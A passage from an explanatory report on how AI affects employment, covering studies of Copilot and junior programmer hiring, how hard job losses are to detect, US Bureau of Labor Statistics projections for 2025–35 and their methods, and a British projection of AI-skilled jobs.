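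The Danish study compares more AI use with less, rather than with none, because about 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots at work even where employers did nothing to promote them. The comparison could also miss employers that stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do their work later, whether or not they use it now. Humlum and Vestergaard did find that chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, often a better-paid one, and 85 per cent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

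The newest study, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, November 2026), found a clear effect on hiring. It examined 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38 per cent of America's programmers. All of them already stored their code on GitHub, a platform owned by Microsoft, where Dillon works. In January 2023 GitHub began selling firms Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code. Large firms found it easier to buy Copilot during a scheduled review of their GitHub contract, and they had set those schedules before Copilot existed. The timing of a firm's review therefore worked somewhat like a lottery for early adoption.

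A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to use Copilot than a firm still waiting to be reviewed. Firms had been hiring about 55 technical workers a quarter, and reviewed firms now hired about 51. Since only some of the reviewed firms adopted Copilot because of the review, the effect on those firms must be several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that they hired 39 a quarter, a fall of 29 per cent. They found no change in separations or in the total number of technical staff.

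Junior software engineers bore most of the loss. Adopters cut their hiring of juniors by roughly 40 per cent. They hired as many experienced engineers as before, but chose people with more experience and more advanced degrees. This helps explain why experiments in which AI speeds up novices the most do not imply more jobs for novices. A manager who can get simple code from Copilot may want fewer people to write it, even if they now write it faster.

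The design addresses most of the rival explanations. Higher interest rates, the tax change and the end of the pandemic boom affected firms regardless of when they were reviewed. Reviews before Copilot went on sale had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants. Offshoring does not explain the fall either, because adopters cut hiring in India, where they employ many engineers, at least as much as at home.

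But the same study shows that AI was not the main cause of the slump in technical hiring. Among firms that never adopted Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7 per cent in January 2022 to 1.8 per cent in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that a wider contraction accounts for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. Their result covers only large firms, so some of the juniors those firms turned away may have found work at smaller ones.

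The American and Danish results conflict less than they seem to. Sixteen fewer hires a quarter at a firm with 8,000 employees is 0.2 per cent of its workforce. After a year at that rate, the firm would be 0.8 per cent smaller than otherwise, which is within the 2 per cent limit that Humlum and Vestergaard put on any effect on hours. A loss concentrated among the young should have been easier to see in their figures for early-career workers. It may be missing because a coding assistant differs from a general chatbot, or because the Danish records end in 2024.

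### How soon a loss would show up

Records up to mid-2026 give good evidence that AI reduced the hiring of junior programmers at large firms. For young people in other exposed jobs, AI is a plausible cause of part of the decline, but no study has separated its share from older trends with much confidence. None of these studies shows widespread layoffs because of AI, but several of the tests could not have detected a fairly large effect.

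Anthropic's economists found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers. They estimate that their test would detect a rise about 1 percentage point larger than in the unexposed group. It would easily detect a doubling of the rate in exposed jobs, from 3 to 6 per cent, but might miss a slower loss of jobs.

Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI will displace 9 per cent of American workers over ten years, or 0.9 per cent a year. If all the displaced workers came from the most exposed quarter of the workforce, that group would lose 3.6 per cent of its workers each year. If each took three months to find another job, unemployment in the group would rise by 0.9 percentage points, just below what the test can detect, so the forecast could be coming true without showing up in the results. If each took six months, unemployment would rise by 1.8 points, which the test could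 detect.

Young people who never get a first job are even harder to find in unemployment figures, because the survey classifies the unemployed by their last occupation and they have none. Some will go back to university or stop looking for work, and the survey then does not count them as unemployed.

Headcounts fall slowly when firms adjust by hiring less. At the rate that Raymond and Dillon found, a firm would need ten quarters to become 2 per cent smaller. BLS's survey of employers adds a delay because each year's figures pool three years of responses, so a sudden fall in an occupation's employment could take up to three years to show in full. Hiring rates by age change first, and payroll data record them monthly. But a recession also affects these rates most, so changes in them are the hardest to attribute to AI.

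Hiring fewer juniors could have an effect that takes decades to appear. Gan suggests that people learn to judge work by first doing it, in which case firms that hire fewer juniors now will later have fewer experienced staff to check AI's output. The number of senior staff would not start to fall until the smaller intakes reached senior level. In Gan's illustration, where about 3 per cent of senior staff leave each year, half of the eventual decline would have happened about 21 years after that.

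## How official forecasters treat AI now

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has used little of this early and disputed evidence in its projections for 2025–35, published on 27 August 2026. The projections assume that technology will change work at about its usual pace, and BLS analysts adjust an occupation's figure for AI only where they find the evidence convincing.

### The projections for 2025–35

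The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects that total employment will grow by 3.5 per cent, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million, after growing by 10.9 per cent in the previous decade. A detailed article on these projections was due later in 2026, but at the start of December its *Projections Overviews* still listed the article as forthcoming. The latest full account of how BLS allows for AI is therefore *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34*, published in January 2026. It attributes the slowdown in total growth to an ageing population, not to AI. The table compares the two editions.

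| Occupational group | Projected growth, 2024–34 | Projected growth, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Office and administrative support | −3.9% | −4.0% |
| Sales | −2.0% | −1.4% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Legal | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Business and financial operations | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| Healthcare support | 12.4% | 13.3% |

Projections for most of the exposed groups hardly changed, except for arts, design and media, where BLS expects generative AI to limit demand. Computer and mathematical occupations dropped from second to fifth place among the fastest-growing groups, but BLS still projects growth of 7.3 per cent because it expects firms to need people to build and run AI systems. It projects 34.6 per cent more data scientists.

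BLS also expects AI to create jobs by increasing demand for electricity and data centres. It projects 58,800 more jobs in utilities and 120,400 more in computing infrastructure and related services. Together these are less than a quarter of the 752,100 jobs it expects office and administrative support to lose.

Those office losses may already be well under way. If 752,100 jobs are 4.0 per cent of the group, it had about 18.8 million jobs in 2025, compared with 19.3 million for 2024 in the previous edition. Allowing for rounding, the drop is between 0.3 and 0.75 million. In January BLS had projected a loss of 0.76 million over ten years. Revised data may account for some of the difference, but the starting number of jobs changed much more than the projected rate of decline.

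BLS projects steep falls mainly for occupations that older technology was already shrinking. According to TechInformed, BLS expects 34 per cent fewer word processors and typists by 2035, 26 per cent fewer data entry keyers and nearly 28 per cent fewer telephone operators. It projects a 5 per cent fall for customer service representatives, who are among the workers most exposed to chatbots.

These figures inform career advice, and state agencies use them to make their own projections, which policymakers consult when deciding what training to fund. Oregon, for example, built the BLS research on AI into its state projections for 2024–34, according to *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*.

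### Why a general speed-up would not change the figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns in its technical note that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than in the past, and it acknowledges that AI has made this more likely. It still assumes normal progress because it has no data to estimate anything else and considers the alternatives "highly speculative".

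BLS adds that faster productivity growth need not change its employment projections. Because BLS assumes full employment, if AI raises output per worker, the projected economy produces more with the same number of people. If the gain is the same in every industry, each industry also keeps the same number of jobs. The 15 per cent gain that Goldman Sachs expects from AI would leave the projected jobs unchanged if it were spread evenly across industries.

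Suppose an economy has two industries, insurance and home care, with 1,000 workers each. If AI raises output per worker by 20 per cent in both, and customers buy 20 per cent more of each, both industries still need 1,000 workers. If only insurance makes that 20 per cent gain, and customers buy 8 per cent more insurance, insurers need 900 workers. Under the full-employment assumption, the other 100 work in home care. BLS says its methods could handle different productivity gains across industries, but that it doesn't know how large the differences would be.

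The argument is sound as arithmetic, but it assumes that people buy proportionally more of everything as they grow richer, which they do not. It also covers industries but not occupations. Suppose clerks are 200 of every 1,000 workers in every industry, and AI halves the time their work takes. Output per worker rises by 11 per cent everywhere, so by this argument each industry keeps its 1,000 workers, but only 111 of them are now clerks. The productivity gain is the same in every industry, yet 44 per cent of the clerks' jobs are gone. Staffing patterns caused most of the error in the BLS projections for 2000, so this omission matters more than the industry totals.

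Because the projections assume full employment, they also can't show AI reducing the total number of jobs. If analysts project fewer clerks or translators, the projections include more jobs elsewhere in the economy.

### What counts as convincing evidence

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), indicates that most of the AI-related changes in the new edition are to staffing patterns in computing, the arts, business, sales and office work. It names only one affected industry, legal services. The analysts considered image and video generators and AI agents as well as chatbots. But the BLS *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions*, which has called AI "Super Intelligence" since November, explains that the projections combine all influences and cannot isolate one technology, so they do not show how many jobs BLS expects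 AI to remove.

Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, defend this caution with two precedents. In the early 2000s BLS analysts saw digital cameras replacing film, so they projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6 per cent between 2004 and 2014, although past data showed no decline. In the 2010s they did not adjust their projections for self-driving trucks, because they expected regulation and safety concerns to delay the technology. The number of heavy-truck drivers then grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

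The second precedent supports BLS. The first is less reassuring. The number of photographic process workers fell by 67 per cent, from 86,300 to 28,800, while the projection implied about 65,900 workers in 2014. The analysts had clear evidence and correctly identified the technology and the direction of change, but they projected only about a third of the decline.

### Claims adjusters, step by step

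Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) staff used AI exposure scores to choose which occupations to research, according to the bureau's *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*. They first used scores from Felten and colleagues and later those from Eloundou and colleagues. The scores did not determine the size of any adjustment to the projections.

For adjusters, the researchers found that insurers were already photographing damage with drones. They expected AI to produce first payout estimates from the photographs and to summarise policies and other documents. They concluded that insurers could handle the same claims with fewer people, so they lowered adjusters' projected share of employment. BLS's table of reasons for such changes lists this one as a "productivity change" that applies in all industries. The table gives the direction of each change but not its size.

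The result was a projected fall of 4.4 per cent, from 345,200 adjusters in 2023 to 330,000 in 2033. The 2033 figure is 8 per cent below the roughly 359,000 there would be if adjusters kept their share of all jobs. Some of the gap may come from insurance growing at a different rate from the whole economy. Even if AI caused all of it, the analysts who made the 1988–2000 projections would have classed it as a small change in share.

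Employment then rose instead. The next edition started from 356,100 adjusters in 2024, 10,900 more than a year earlier, and projected a fall of 5.1 per cent to 337,900 in 2034. BLS now projected a slightly faster rate of decline, but more adjusters in 2034 than it had previously projected for 2033.

Hiring may give an earlier signal. Rodriguez (2026), in *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI*, reports that postings for entry-level adjusters have halved since early 2024. Suppose 6 per cent of adjusters leave each year and insurers normally replace all of them with beginners. If insurers hired only half as many beginners, the occupation would shrink by 3 per cent a year, or 26 per cent in a decade, about five times the projected fall. That is an upper estimate, since insurers may be hiring experienced adjusters instead, and weak hiring across the economy probably explains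 part of the drop in postings.

For other exposed occupations, BLS judged that growing demand would outweigh the time saved. Machovec and colleagues expected cheaper software to sell in greater quantities, so BLS projected that the number of software developers would grow by 17.9 per cent from 2023 to 2033. It projected 17.1 per cent growth for personal financial advisers, partly because automated advice had attracted few older clients. In a 2023 survey, only 5.9 per cent of users of automated advice were in their sixties or older. Each projection depends on an assumed elasticity of demand, but BLS explains its reasoning in words and publishes no number that a later auditor could check.

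### Four categories of exposure

BLS published a rating of each occupation's exposure to AI alongside its August projections, but keeps the two separate. The rating combines scores from Felten, Eloundou, Eisfeldt and their colleagues, based on what AI from mid-2023 or earlier could do, with scores from Anthropic and Microsoft, based on how AI is used.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) converted each score into a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score, to put all five sources on one scale. It then took the median rank of the three theoretical sources and the median of the two based on use. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90 and use ranks of 0.60 and 0.80 gets the pair 0.85 and 0.70. BLS used a clustering algorithm, which groups occupations with similar pairs, to sort all 831 into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. It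 had to estimate at least one missing rank for 75 occupations.

The five sources are not fully independent, because Eisfeldt's and Anthropic's scores both build on Eloundou's. When the Eloundou and Eisfeldt ranks are close, the median is usually one of them or falls between them, so the third theoretical source rarely has much influence.

Ranking also removes any information about the level of exposure. If AI became able to do twice as much of every occupation's work, no occupation would change category, and the "very high" group would still contain the same 206 occupations, a quarter of the total.

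BLS warns that a category is not a forecast, and its projections vary within a single category. Customer service representatives, web developers and personal financial advisers are all in the very high group, but BLS projects a 5 per cent fall for customer service representatives and growth of nearly 4 per cent for web developers. The low group includes firefighters, dental hygienists and maids.

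### The first count of 18 exposed occupations

In November 2024 BLS named 18 occupations as examples of those it expected AI to affect. In May 2026 Bloomberg checked their employment in a story that the Daily Herald ran as *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. The occupations had about 10 million jobs, and their employment fell by 0.2 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent.

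The result depends heavily on two occupations. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers rose fast as healthcare expanded, employment in the other 17 fell by 1.6 per cent. Excluding customer service representatives instead, who lost 130,180 jobs, employment in the other 17 grew by about 1.5 per cent, faster than the economy. Leaving out medical secretaries is hard to justify, since BLS had put them on the list and expected demand for healthcare to outweigh the effect of AI on their work.

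The count is more informative about single occupations. Employment of customer service representatives fell by 4.8 per cent in that one year. BLS projects a fall of 5 per cent over all of 2025–35, as it did for 2023–33. If employment fell by 4.8 per cent every year, it would be down 39 per cent after a decade. One year's figure is a poor guide to the next ten years, and firms may have been cutting back for reasons other than AI, but BLS is assuming that the decline will almost stop. It assumed the same about telemarketers in 2008, and their decline sped up.

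Similarly, employment of sales engineers fell by 13.2 per cent between May 2022 and May 2025, yet in January 2026 BLS projected growth of 5.5 per cent for 2024–34. Employment of broadcast announcers and radio disc jockeys fell by 20.8 per cent in the same three years, and BLS projected a further fall of 5.5 per cent over the decade. These figures show that BLS treated recent losses as temporary even in occupations where it expected AI to reduce demand. They do not prove the projections wrong, because the losses began before the projection period.

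### Britain's projections of AI skills

The British government used projections more as the old manpower plans did, to find out what training the country will need. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Bosworth and Cárdenas-Rubio, 2026), which it commissioned from the University of Warwick, projected that jobs directly involving AI would rise from 158,000 in 2024 to 3.9 million in 2035. The report concluded that education providers, employers and government may need to train a significant part of the workforce.

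The study uses an existing model of the British labour market, which projects jobs by industry and occupation to 2035 under four scenarios. It takes the scenario in which technology both creates and destroys jobs, and uses online job adverts to identify the occupations in which some employers ask for AI skills. Under this scenario, employment in those occupations grows by 12.4 per cent, from about 8.6 million to 9.7 million.

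Most people in those occupations do not work with AI, so Bosworth and Cárdenas-Rubio estimated the share who do. For 2024 they used the share of job adverts that mention AI. For later years they used AI's share of new patents in each industry, assuming that firms adopt inventions five years after they are patented. The projection implies that the share of these jobs involving AI rises from 1.8 to about 40 per cent. The table separates this assumed rise from the growth of the occupations.

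| Assumption about 2024–35 | Jobs involving AI in 2035 |
|---|---|
| Occupations grow by 12.4%, AI share rises to 40% | 3.9 million |
| Occupations do not grow, AI share rises to 40% | 3.5 million |
| Occupations grow by 12.4%, AI share stays at 1.8% | 178,000 |

Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from the patents rather than the labour-market model. Bosworth and Cárdenas-Rubio had only 11 years of patent data, and AI patents were still growing too fast to show where the curve would flatten. They fitted a curve for each industry and replaced it with a straight line if it passed 100 per cent. They acknowledge having no evidence on how long firms take to adopt AI, and also ran the calculation with lags of seven and nine years.

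The patent shares are also hard to compare across industries. Education had few patents before AI, so AI made up a third of education patents by 2023 even though there were not many AI patents. In the scenario, vocational and industrial trainers have the fastest growth in AI jobs of any occupation, possibly because there were so few earlier patents. Bosworth and Cárdenas-Rubio recognise the general problem but decided their scenario did not need a correction for it.

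Most of the 3.9 million are existing jobs that come to involve AI, and the study did not examine how many jobs AI would remove. The figure also depends on what counts as involving AI. The largest of the study's three groups, called implementers, consists of people who use AI tools and understand how to apply them in their field. A survey found that a quarter of British workers, or more than 7 million people, were already using AI by early 2024. If using AI were enough to count, Britain would have passed the projection for 2035 before the study began its count.

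A college would also need to know which skills to teach, but most of the adverts listed nothing more specific than machine learning.
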